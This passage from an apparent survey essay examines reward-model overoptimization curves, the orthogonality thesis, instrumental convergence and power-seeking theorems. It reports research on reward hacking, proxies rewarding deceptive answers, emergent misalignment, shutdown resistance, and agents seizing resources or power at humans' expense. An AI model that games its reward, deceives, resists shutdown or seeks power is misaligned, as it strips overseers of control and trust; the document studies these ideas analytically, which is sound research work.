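Plain log C scored 0.990 for the same proxy, and slightly beat √log C when the labels were noisy. Similar scores are expected, because log C only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, as C goes from 600 to 300,000, and a square root is nearly a straight line over that range. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, √log C fit better than log C, and the differences were statistically significant. The experiments strongly support slow, logarithmic growth, but give much weaker support for the square root. They also tested only how the peak depends on C, not how the gold score changes with K.

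There is a larger gap between the proof and the experiment. The proof assumes that comparisons are informative only about the responses in them. But the 128 test prompts were not among the training prompts, so the proxies had not seen the responses they had to rank. If "response" is read literally, the model implies no gain. The model can apply only if "response" means a kind of response that recurs across prompts, and p measures how well preferences generalize. Nobody has measured p, and the two constants in the fit would absorb its effect.

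### Where the decline comes from

The bound rises and then levels off but never falls, so it doesn't explain a falling gold score. A falling score doesn't contradict the bound, though, because a policy can always do worse than an upper bound.

The proxy in Aouad and colleagues' proof can't cause the gold score to decline. It scores each response at its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so a policy's expected proxy score equals its expected gold score, and a larger budget can't lower either expectation. The gold score can fall only if the proxy rates some responses higher than the evidence justifies.

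Monteiro Paes and colleagues give an exact formula that allows for this. If training maximizes a proxy M with penalty weight β, the gain in the goal G is

covariance of G and exp(M/β)/Z under the starting policy

This holds because π* multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(M/β)/Z, a factor that averages 1. Suppose a model's answers are poor half the time (proxy 0, gold 0), good 49 percent of the time (proxy 1, gold 1) and deceptive 1 percent of the time (proxy 2, gold 0).

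| Penalty weight β | Divergence in nats | Expected proxy | Expected gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 1.51 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 4.6 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

This is the hump that Gao and colleagues measured, but it depends entirely on the deceptive answers. If those answers had a gold value of 1 instead of 0, the gold score would climb all the way to 1. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simpler case, in which the proxy is too high by the same amount everywhere. Such a proxy still ranks every response correctly, so best-of-n sampling with it produces no decline in the gold score.

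If the proxy and the goal are jointly normal, the covariance formula makes R a linear function of d. With a gold variance of 1, R equals √2 ρd, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and gold, so a is √2 ρ (about 1.26 when ρ is 0.89) and b is zero. Gao and colleagues attributed b mainly to extremal Goodhart, which is the likely cause but doesn't provide a way to calculate b.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to deriving the decline. It shows that, for a sampling method that approximates π*, the gold score peaks when gold and proxy scores are no longer correlated among the responses the method currently selects. In the table, this happens when the expected proxy score reaches 1, at a β just above 0.5. Finding the peak this way requires gold scores for a sample of responses.

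In a theorem called "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", Khalaf and colleagues also state that as n grows in best-of-n sampling, the gold score either moves in only one direction or reverses exactly once. They acknowledge that, despite its name, the theorem allows a gold score that only rises.

The theorem is also too general, because it covers any bounded, non-negative gold reward. Suppose answers are worthless in the bottom half of the proxy's ranking, good from the 50th to the 90th percentile, worthless from the 90th to the 99.9th, and good above that. Best-of-n then returns a good answer with probability 0.40 for n = 1, 0.61 for n = 3, 0.05 for n = 50 and 0.63 for n = 1,000, so the curve turns twice. The curve turns at most once if the gold reward rises and then falls as the proxy score increases, which may well be the usual case.

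### Judges that write out a verdict

Many developers now use generative reward models, which are language models that read two responses and write which is better. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) used them to train policies to write stories. The gold judge had 32 billion parameters and had learned from Reddit votes. The proxy judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, learned from the gold judge's verdicts. Some reasoned before answering and others answered straight away.

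The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the judges that answered straight away, at every size. But policies trained with the judges that answered straight away reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. One reasoning judge also produced a better policy when it was 79.2 percent accurate than after further training raised its accuracy to 82.3 percent.

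Raychev and colleagues compared two kinds of judge trained on the same gold labels and found that the more accurate judge was often the worse one to train against. Neither Gao and colleagues' curves nor the √log C law predicts this difference, and the formulas can account for it only through constants fitted afterwards. Gao and colleagues had earlier found weak evidence that proxies with equal error on held-out comparisons hold up equally well under optimization, whatever their size and training data.

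The gold rating still fell in some runs. As one policy trained against a reasoning judge, its rating from that judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating dropped from 803 to 502. But Raychev and colleagues did not offer a curve in d as evidence, because some of their divergence records had been smoothed and they couldn't fully reconstruct how. Instead, they fitted the gold rating to the logarithms of policy size and judge size. The fit explained 95.2 percent of the variance, but it used six coefficients for 16 configurations, and they call it descriptive.

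The comparison between judges also depends on the gold judge, which itself answers without reasoning and may be biased towards policies trained by similar judges. When Raychev and colleagues used a different model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story from the answer-only side 42 times, close to an even split.

### How far the curve has become a special law

As of December 2026, Gao and colleagues' curves are still a fitted regularity, although theorists can now derive part of them. The √K rise is a special law of the reward-minus-divergence schema, derived by assuming that rewards are normally distributed. Deriving the plateau requires a further premise about what comparisons reveal. This is progress at step 4 because neither result came from fitting a curve.

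The decline, which first made the curves important to alignment researchers, still has to be measured. To predict it, the covariance formula needs to include how gold and proxy scores vary together among the responses that the proxy rates highest, and researchers still have to measure or assume this. When Bohr derived Balmer's formula, he could also calculate its constant from known quantities, but nobody can calculate b that way.

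At step 3, the curves also fit DPO, but only after Rafailov and colleagues refitted the constants. At step 5, the best-of-n formula has one successful advance prediction, while M = G + ξ has none. A developer who can obtain some gold scores can use the best-of-n formula to estimate where to stop. But the gold scores in all these experiments came from other models, so the constants measure how a small model departs from a large one. Gao and colleagues warn that their setup leaves out any difference between the labels and what people intend.

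## The orthogonality thesis

The reward-minus-divergence objective has a solution for any reward function, whether the reward tracks human welfare or counts paperclips. The orthogonality thesis makes a similar claim about intelligent agents. Nick Bostrom named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), writing that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". By intelligence he meant roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. His examples of final goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and making as many paperclips as possible.

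The thesis opposes the common intuition that a more intelligent AI would also be a more moral one. Myers and Everett (2026) describe this as an unspoken assumption in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*

### A claim about possible agents

With quantifiers, the thesis becomes:

For almost every level of intelligence and almost every final goal, there is a possible agent that has both.

The orthogonality thesis needs the word "almost" because, for example, an agent that urgently wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long. So in *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong (2013) excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, as well as goals too complex to use, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to check. He also concentrates on high intelligence, because one can always make an agent stupider.

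Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia entry by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, stresses that for each goal, the thesis requires only one suitable agent among all possible designs. A design that can care only about its own sensory data is not a counterexample, because a different design might care about diamonds. Swapping the quantifiers gives the much stronger claim that a single agent could take on any goal, which *Orthogonality is expensive* calls orthogonality at runtime.

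People also use the name for claims that aren't about possibility at all.

| Reading | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Some possible agent combines high intelligence with almost any given goal | A large class of goals that no intelligent agent could have |
| Strong form | Such an agent needs no complications beyond the difficulty of its goal | Goals that make an agent less capable for some other reason |
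| Likelihood | Training may well produce capable AI with goals that people don't want | Capable trained systems that nearly always have acceptable goals |
| Independence | An AI's intelligence gives no information about its goals | A correlation between the two |

Suppose half of all weak AI systems want to help people, and 99.9 percent of highly capable ones do. The independence claim is then false, but the possibility claim is still true, because the other 0.1 percent of highly capable systems have different goals. Now suppose 99 percent want to help people at every level of intelligence. The independence claim is then true, but most AI is still friendly. To conclude that AI is likely to be dangerous, we also need to know which goals developers' methods tend to produce.

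Bostrom noted that his thesis concerns logical possibility and doesn't imply that any goal would be easy to build in. But readers often take it to mean that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* reports a small poll on what the thesis implies, in which 14 of 16 people chose "no relationship or only an extremely weak relationship" between intelligence and goals. In a reworded version, 10 of 13 chose descriptions of theoretical possibility. The name adds to the confusion, because statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated".

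### Arguments for the thesis

The simplest argument comes from decision theory. Suppose an agent can use a plot of land to build a factory, with a 90 percent chance of getting 1,000 paperclips, or to plant trees, with an 80 percent chance of getting 200 trees. If it values only paperclips, at 1 each, the factory has an expected utility of 900 and planting has 0. If it values only trees, at 1 each, the figures are 0 and 160. The forecasts and the method of calculation are the same in both cases, and only the utility function differs.

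*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that decision theory assumes this separation of goals from intelligence from the start, whereas evolved organisms learn what they need to survive. But to show that the separation is possible, one design that has it is enough, provided the design could work in the real world. Armstrong begins with AIXI, a theoretical agent that is extremely good at collecting any reward signal but that no computer can run. He then imagines AIXI designing a machine that could exist in our universe and would pursue some goal G. Anyone who thinks G is incompatible with intelligence must hold that both AIXI and a rich human society with a million years to try would fail to design such a machine.

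Armstrong also gives a more concrete argument involving an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. Engineers could connect the oracle to a human-level AI with goal G. The AI would ask what each available action would lead to and choose the best one for G, so the pair would be a superintelligent agent with goal G. A critic would have to deny either that such an oracle is possible or that a human-level AI could have the goal. The second is hard to deny for any goal that some person has had, and human goals have ranged from sainthood to serial murder. Armstrong concedes that his arguments don't prove the thesis for agents that people could actually build, but he thinks they make it more likely.

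David Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate action without some desire also supports the thesis. If he was right, a paperclip maximizer could learn every fact about ethics and still have no reason to stop making paperclips. Bostrom thinks the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong, for instance if an agent had desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs motivated.

Arbital relies on the weaker claim that an agent can answer factual questions without settling what is good. If aliens offered a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special difficulty working out how to make many. A machine that simply wanted paperclips would face the same factual questions and could use the same answers.

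### Could a superintelligence reason its way to morality?

An intelligent enough machine might discover that its goal is wrong and give it up. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, points out that this would require three contested assumptions. Objective moral truths must exist (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them (he calls this moral cognitivism), and knowing them must compel the agent to act on them (moral internalism). Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 percent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned toward realism and 41 percent toward internalism. The figures don't show how many held both views.

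Dung argues that internalism, as philosophers usually understand it, is compatible with the orthogonality thesis. Internalists hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without feeling some motivation to avoid it. If a machine wrote excellent ethics papers and then killed people to make paperclips, an internalist would conclude that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but would have no grounds to deny that such a machine could exist. Only a stronger view, that moral truth motivates every mind able to understand it, contradicts the thesis.

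Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis for intelligence in Bostrom's sense but object to its use in the usual argument for existential risk. That argument combines the thesis with the premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. They think this premise requires general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and reconsider its purpose. For example, a superhuman Go program able to work out that being switched off would make it lose should also be able to work out that some things matter more than Go. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the argument is invalid.

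Häggström answers that the program could consider whether Go matters most, but would need a standard for deciding. Its only standard is the number of games it wins, and by that standard, giving up Go is usually a mistake. It might change its goal if, for example, a more powerful AI threatened to stop it from ever winning again unless it did. Dung similarly distinguishes being able to revise a goal from having a motive to do so.

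This reply works for an agent that judges everything by one fixed goal, which people don't do. Häggström admits that his defence is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have such a stable goal. So Müller and Cannon haven't refuted the thesis, but they have shown that the risk argument still needs a reason to expect real systems to have such fixed goals.

### The cost of complicated goals

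Bostrom allowed that a very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motives, because they would take too much memory. He called this a weak constraint, but Lincoln Cannon thinks at least two of Bostrom's constraints are strong (*How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?*, 2012). In the discussion of her essay *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), Jessica Taylor gives the example of animals that can't do mathematics and so don't value mathematical beauty as human mathematicians do. Such limits rule out many combinations of low intelligence and complex goals, but they don't affect Armstrong's version, which concerns only high intelligence.

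The strong form is easier to challenge. Taylor interprets it as the claim that an agent's code is about as long as the code for its intelligence plus the code for its goal, plus a constant. She doubts that agents divide so neatly, since an agent that learns more may also change the concepts it uses to define its goal. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) adds that a paperclip maximizer would have to keep translating "paperclip" into new terms as its understanding of physics improved, and might lose to rivals that value intelligence itself. The essay accepts that a paperclip maximizer is possible and disputes only whether one would survive training and competition. Nobody has measured how much work the translation would take, and it could be very little for a machine that understands physics well enough to be a threat.

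A failure of the thesis would not necessarily be good news. In the Arbital discussion, alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers human values much more likely than paperclips to be an exception to it.

### Goals and capability in trained models

Reinforcement learning provides small-scale examples of the thesis. As Dung notes, researchers can train a system to excel at maximizing almost any reward function, including a badly chosen one. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles endlessly because this earned points. It is an open question whether the reward function could be chosen as freely for a superintelligence, which could do a wide range of real-world tasks.

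*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) concludes that general intelligence naturally brings common sense, and that this challenges the orthogonality thesis and makes the paperclip scenario unlikely. It tests what language models say they would do in situations based on 824 works of science fiction, and compares their choices with people's. Models given a written set of principles chose acceptable actions 95.8 percent of the time, compared with 21.2 percent for the fictional machines. But without the principles, the models scored 79.4 percent, and an adversarial prompt lowered that to 23.3 percent. The prompt changed the models' choices without retraining them, so their knowledge did not guarantee good choices.

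*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) looked for goals in language models' preferences. It asked models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, then fitted a utility to each outcome for each model. More capable models had more consistent preferences and more similar utilities. This is evidence against the independence of capability and goals, at least among current models. However, the models learned from much of the same text, which the paper suggests may explain the similarity. A better test would compare equally capable models deliberately trained on different data and toward different goals.

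Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, changed a model's apparent values by accident. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. When asked eight selected questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did. A control model trained on the same flawed code did not become broadly misaligned when the users in the training examples had asked for the code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

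The two models learned to write the same code but ended up with different apparent values, which suggests that models with the same skill can have different goals. But Betley and colleagues also found that a narrow change in training altered the model's answers on many subjects. Developers therefore can't assume that they will change only one value at a time, even if every combination of values is possible.

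All this evidence bears on the likelihood and independence claims. The models come from a few training methods, so a survey of them can't show that other combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible. Evidence against the possibility claim would have to come from people who tried hard to build a capable agent with a particular goal and kept failing, and even they might have missed a method. But one capable system with a strange goal would confirm the thesis for that goal and level of capability.

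### Applying the six steps

The thesis passes step 1. At step 2, the result depends on the definition of intelligence. The thesis is close to true by definition if intelligence means skill at achieving whatever goal one has, and false by definition if it includes choosing worthwhile goals. Bostrom's definition leaves the thesis with some content, because having a certain goal might still make an agent worse at prediction or planning. But Armstrong's exclusion of goals that aren't of "feasible complexity" needs a complexity limit set in advance. Otherwise a defender could exclude any goal that turned out to be incompatible with high intelligence.

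The orthogonality thesis stops at step 3. Applying it to a paperclip maximizer and then to a Go program changes only the name of the goal. This requires no knowledge of wire or board games, and in each case the thesis implies only that such an agent could exist. Its defenders can derive it for agents that maximize expected utility, but the derivation comes from decision theory, which already leaves the choice of utility function open.

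The papers that cite the thesis use it as a premise or a distinction. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) uses it to argue that wisdom is different from intelligence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses it as one step in an argument from power-seeking to catastrophe. The version used there is modest, claiming only that high intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular final goal. Neither use requires a calculation. As of December 2026, the thesis is a slogan, though a fairly precise one that is probably true as a claim about what is possible.

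### An assumption that lets researchers vary the goal

The best case for the thesis is that researchers use it as a background assumption rather than a premise from which they derive results. A physicist assumes that a stone has the same mass whether it is falling or hanging from a spring, so she can change f in f = ma and keep m. Alignment researchers similarly change an agent's utility function and hold its competence fixed when they compare policies trained on a proxy with policies trained on the true goal, or ask what agents with randomly chosen reward functions would have in common. The results come from decision theory or a model of training, but these comparisons would make little sense if each new goal also changed how well the agent could plan.

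This assumption is safest for an agent with separate parts for predicting the world, planning and scoring outcomes, because a researcher can replace only the scoring part. *Orthogonality is expensive* points out that many trained systems aren't built this way, because planning from scratch at every step takes too much computation. They learn directly which actions earn reward, and may never learn facts that matter only for other goals. For example, editing a line of code can't make a policy that has learned to win at Go start losing on purpose. Researchers who retrain such a system on a new reward should therefore measure its competence again, since a reward that comes too rarely, for instance, can make the agent weaker as well as change its goal.

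## Instrumental convergence in decision theory

Some of an agent's behaviour may be predictable even if its final goal could be almost anything, as the orthogonality thesis holds. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) predicted that almost any sufficiently advanced AI system would protect itself, acquire resources, improve itself and keep others from changing its goals. He called these tendencies "drives" and thought they would appear unless designers explicitly counteracted them.

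Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, restated the argument using the example of a chess robot. A robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play once someone turns it off. It should also try to get more resources if they would help it play better. He thinks the same logic applies to almost any simple goal, apart from a few "perverse" ones such as turning oneself off.

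Bostrom named this idea *instrumental convergence* in 2012, in the same paper as the orthogonality thesis. By his definition, some things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations. He inferred that such things are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He listed self-preservation, keeping one's goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources, and later writers added power.

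### Useful, pursued, and pursued to catastrophe

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims. *Goal Realization* is the claim that some things would help with a wide range of goals. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* is the claim that these agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. In his definition, Bostrom asserts the first claim and infers the second from it, but an argument that AI will disempower humanity needs the third.

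People are counterexamples to both steps. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Gallow notes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him too, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Some people reply that doing such things would have few drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires, which were supposed to be unknown.

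Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument for instrumental convergence needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. Defining it as raising the chance of achieving the goal works for a goal such as winning a game, but making as many paperclips as possible is a matter of degree.

### An agent that burns other people's bits

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) is an early attempt to state the thesis mathematically. It divides the universe into regions, and an agent's total utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to each region's final state. Actions can use or produce resources, and the agent can use resources from one region for actions in another. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in some region, can extract resources there without a net loss of resources, and could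 use them to do better elsewhere than it could without them. Then every optimal strategy extracts resources from that region.

In the "Bit Universe", each region contains bits. The agent can destroy a bit to gain one unit of energy, or spend one unit to switch a bit between 0 and 1. Suppose humans live in a region with ten 1s, and the agent wants 1s in its own region, which has ten 0s. Without touching the humans' bits, it can destroy five of its own and change the other five to 1s, for a utility of 5. If it destroys all ten of the humans' bits, it can change all ten of its own to 1s, for a utility of 10. It would leave the humans' bits alone only if it valued each of their 1s at least half as much as one of its own.

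This model covers the case in which taking resources yields at least as much as it uses, but it does not establish how often that happens. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it is true of Earth, because the land gets plenty of sunlight and has energy-rich plants. They admit that treating the agent as separate from its environment makes self-preservation awkward to model.

### Agents with random desires

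Gallow asks what an agent would do if someone picked its desires at random. Each possible world gets a number for how well it satisfies those desires. He assumes that the average number is the same for every world, that each number is as likely to fall a given amount below this average as above it, and that the numbers are independent of each other. He also lets the agent care about its own actions, so buying a paperclip and stealing one lead to different worlds.

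Under these assumptions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. But Gallow finds three biases when the agent has more than two acts to choose from or will face further choices later.

The agent tends to choose acts with less uncertain outcomes. An uncertain act's expected utility is an average of several random numbers, and an average is less likely than a single number to be very high or very low. Suppose one act has a certain outcome, a second has two equally likely outcomes and a third has four. If the outcomes' utilities come from the same normal distribution, the agent chooses these acts 38, 33 and 29 percent of the time.

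An agent with random desires also tends to preserve them. Suppose it can keep its desires and later choose between *a* and *b*, or change them so that it will certainly choose *a*. Keeping them gives it the better of two random values, while changing them gives it only one. If all three values come from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two times in three. It also tends to make choices that leave it more choices later. If it can have one of five prizes, offered on successive days, it waits on the first day 80 percent of the time, because the first prize is its favourite only one time in five.

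Gallow denies that these biases amount to seeking power or survival. He imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. The bias toward having more choices favours roulette. Cognitive enhancement may leave more to chance, because the agent can't predict what its smarter self will do. A bias can also be real but tiny. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but unlikely to say either. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the remaining item on Bostrom's list, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

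Gallow's weakest assumption is independence, since an agent that wants paperclips will value a world with a million of them about as much as one with a million and one. Also, first steps can differ in their odds even when every plan is equally likely to be the best. If nine of ten such plans begin with making money, the best plan begins that way 90 percent of the time. Gallow's third bias allows for this, but plans with more choices may also leave more to chance. He told one commenter that he had no idea which bias would be stronger in the commenter's example, and he asked critics of his probability distribution to propose another.

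### Power as a set of lotteries

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney defends a version of the instrumental convergence thesis with weaker assumptions about goals. He wanted a more general result than the theorems about Markov decision processes by Alexander Turner and colleagues.

Tarsney's agent moves through a decision tree, a finite diagram of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes. A strategy for the tree gives each outcome some probability, and he calls the resulting distribution a lottery. If L(t) is the set of lotteries that the agent can still obtain from point t, then reaching t has the value

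u(t) = the largest value of Σ p(o) u(o) for any lottery p in L(t)

where u(o) is the agent's utility for outcome o. He represents ignorance about the agent's goals with a random utility function that satisfies three conditions.

- It is *symmetric*: exchanging the utilities of any outcomes gives an equally likely utility function.
- It is *regular*: no range of utility functions has probability zero, unless the range has no volume.
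- It is *almost surely non-uniform*: the probability that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero.

A definition of power is *weakly* convergent if, whenever it ranks one option above another, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked option. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose that option, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every distribution that satisfies the three conditions. Tarsney considers four definitions of power.

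| Sense of power | Option A gives more power than B if | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B does, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | A's lotteries extend beyond B's in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after relabelling the outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after relabelling the outcomes | Strict |

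The proof for inclusion begins with the fact that an agent with more lotteries can't do worse, since it can still choose whatever it would have chosen before. For every added lottery, some utility function ranks it above all the old ones, and so do all utility functions close enough to that one. Regularity gives these functions a positive probability. Agents that gain nothing from the extra lotteries choose between the two sets at random, so overall more than half choose the larger set.

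Suppose the smaller set of lotteries lies in the interior of the larger set, and take the agent's favourite lottery in the smaller set. The larger set extends beyond that lottery in every direction, so the agent can move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. The agent therefore gains from having the larger set unless it values all outcomes equally.

Suppose an agent can give any one of three outcomes a probability of 0.6, with 0.2 for each of the others. With extra resources it can raise the chosen outcome to 0.8, leaving 0.1 for each of the others. If its utilities are 1, 0.5 and 0, its expected utility rises from 0.7 to 0.85. For any utilities, the gain is

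0.3 × (highest utility − average utility)

This is positive unless all three utilities are equal, so every agent that isn't indifferent between the outcomes prefers to have the resources. The agent in the example would accept up to about an 18 percent chance of its worst outcome to get them, since 0.82 × 0.85 is about 0.7. An agent with utilities of 1, 0 and 0 would accept up to 25 percent, and one with utilities of 1, 1 and 0 would accept only up to 11 percent.

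Permuted inclusion is meant to make power depend on how many lotteries an agent can reach, not on which ones. Tarsney gives an example in which the more powerful option has no advantage. Going up gives the first outcome a probability of 1/2, the second 1/3 and the third 1/6. Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If we swap the labels of the first two outcomes, going down offers everything that going up does and one more lottery. But an agent that prefers the first outcome to the second goes up, and one with the opposite preference goes down. The two choices are equally likely because the extra lottery appeals only to agents that would have gone down anyway.

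### Survival, information and resources

Tarsney treats several items on Bostrom's list as special cases of power. A destroyed agent can't affect anything, so only one lottery is available to it. If it could have produced the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, then a surviving agent has that lottery available and usually others too.

Information works in a similar way. Suppose one of two buttons produces outcome *a* and the other *b*, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Pressing either button gives it a 50 percent chance of each outcome. If it can look first for free, it can choose *a* or *b* with certainty, or ignore what it learned and keep the original odds. In general, free information never removes a lottery from the agent's options.

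All-purpose resources such as money or energy may extend the agent's lotteries in every direction, as in the example with 0.6 and 0.8. Tarsney considers this link more tenuous because it assumes that the resources help with any goal.

Tarsney's results look much stronger than Gallow's partly because Tarsney's examples treat an outcome as the same however the agent reaches it. If the agent can also care whether it took the resources, the example has six outcomes, three with the resources and three without. The two sets of lotteries no longer overlap, so neither inclusion nor interiority applies. If the six utilities are independent draws from one normal distribution, the agent takes the resources only about 60 percent of the time. Tarsney accepts that an aversion to seeking power would rule out absolute convergence. He suggests that the weaker kinds might survive, because someone who knows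 nothing about an agent's goals should consider an attraction to power just as likely as an aversion.

### Options that power cannot rank

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither option offers every lottery the other does. Tarsney proves that no measure of power that ranks every pair of options can be convergent.

In his example, an agent can either eliminate one outcome and leave the rest equally likely, or make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. With ten outcomes, eliminating one gives the other nine a probability of 1/9 each. Boosting one gives it a probability of 1/4 and the others 1/12 each.

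| Agent's utilities | Eliminate one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| One outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please wants the power to avoid its one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants the power to make its one good outcome more likely. Both are compatible with symmetry, and distributions that satisfy regularity can come arbitrarily close to either. So nobody can predict which option a random agent will prefer without knowing more about where its goals come from.

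Tarsney thinks the prediction is more informative when an agent could get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent has a better option, and almost-absolute power is almost as attractive. In the example above, both agents would score 1 with absolute power. The hard-to-please agent would accept up to a 75 percent chance of a worthless outcome to get it, while the easy-to-please agent would risk nothing because it can already score 1 by eliminating its bad outcome. If future AI systems must compete with many others and none can hope for such power, Tarsney expects the thesis to predict relatively little about them.

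Even absolute power in this sense need not harm anyone. Tarsney describes a group ordering pizza in which everyone would go along with any topping that anyone else suggested. Each member can bring about any outcome, so each has absolute power. When agents want different things and won't defer to each other, one agent's power comes partly at another's expense, but he leaves the conditions for this to future work. His theorems therefore support Thorstad's second claim in some situations but do not prove the third.

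### Is the thesis true by definition?

Gallow points out that some definitions of "power" make the instrumental convergence thesis a tautology. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without giving anything up, then power is useful for any end. Free birthday candles are useful for any end in the same sense, and we shouldn't conclude from this that a superintelligence will collect them.

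If power is defined by how well an agent achieves its own ends, the claim that agents seek power becomes a tautology. Kuhn found the same problem in Ohm's law, which is true by definition if resistance is defined as voltage divided by current. Tarsney instead defines power by the lotteries an agent can reach, which one can list without knowing what the agent wants. Permuted inclusion is good evidence that this avoids the tautology, because it is a natural definition of power for which strict convergence turned out to be false.

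Tarsney's propositions are theorems, so no observation could refute them, whereas a measurement with a Wheatstone bridge could refute Ohm's law. If a real agent turned down an option that extended its lotteries in every direction, we would conclude that it wasn't maximizing expected utility, that it was indifferent, or that we had listed the outcomes wrongly.

### The thesis in words and the theorems

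As of December 2026, the verbal thesis is a slogan. At step 1, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) writes it with variables, as the claim that for many pairs of a final goal G and a situation S, an agent with goal G in situation S will probably try to preserve itself, but Bostrom's phrase "a wide range" doesn't specify how to count goals. The thesis fails step 3 because replacing Omohundro's chess robot with a paperclip maximizer changes only the nouns. Working out whether either would resist shutdown requires its options, their probabilities and their drawbacks, none of which the thesis supplies.

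People also use the name "instrumental convergence" for different claims. *The Veto Variable* (2026) calls it an "empirical-theoretical result" that holds for capable agents whatever their final goal. But Omohundro allowed exceptions, and the paper itself cites Gallow's finding that random desires produce only biases. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses a language model to score individual responses for unrequested intermediate goals, such as self-preservation or deception. A high score may reveal a real problem, but it doesn't show that agents with other final goals would behave the same way. Tests of shutdown resistance are hard to interpret too. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Rajamanoharan and Nanda's criticism that one apparent case may have come from conflicting instructions.

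Tarsney's version is a theorem with fixed premises. It passes steps 1 and 2 on paper, and his proof that power can't rank every pair of options is a result at step 4. At step 3, survival and information require different knowledge, but only to check that a premise holds, and the conclusion is the same each time. At step 5, nobody has listed the lotteries available to a real AI system. Hardly any work has been done on step 6. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), which measures how often language-model agents pursue instrumental behaviours, cites Tarsney's paper, but that measurement doesn't require his theorems.

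The calculations with 0.6 and 0.8 use expected utility, a general formula that doesn't specify the utilities or the available lotteries. Calculating how often agents would give up a given amount to gain power also requires a probability for each utility function. Tarsney leaves this to future research, and he doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random.

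## Power-seeking theorems in Markov decision processes

The theorems that Tarsney wanted to generalize are about Markov decision processes. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced the approach that most of them follow, which is to fix the environment and ask which actions are optimal under most reward functions. In many environments where the agent can shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to stay on.

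### Visit distributions and power

In an environment with states and actions but no rewards yet, a policy that starts in a given state produces a *visit distribution*, which lists how often the agent will be in each state, counting a visit at step t as γᵗ. If γ is 0.9 and the agent never leaves its first state, the value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 for that state and 0 for all others. If the agent alternates between two states, the values are 5.26 for the first and 4.74 for the second.

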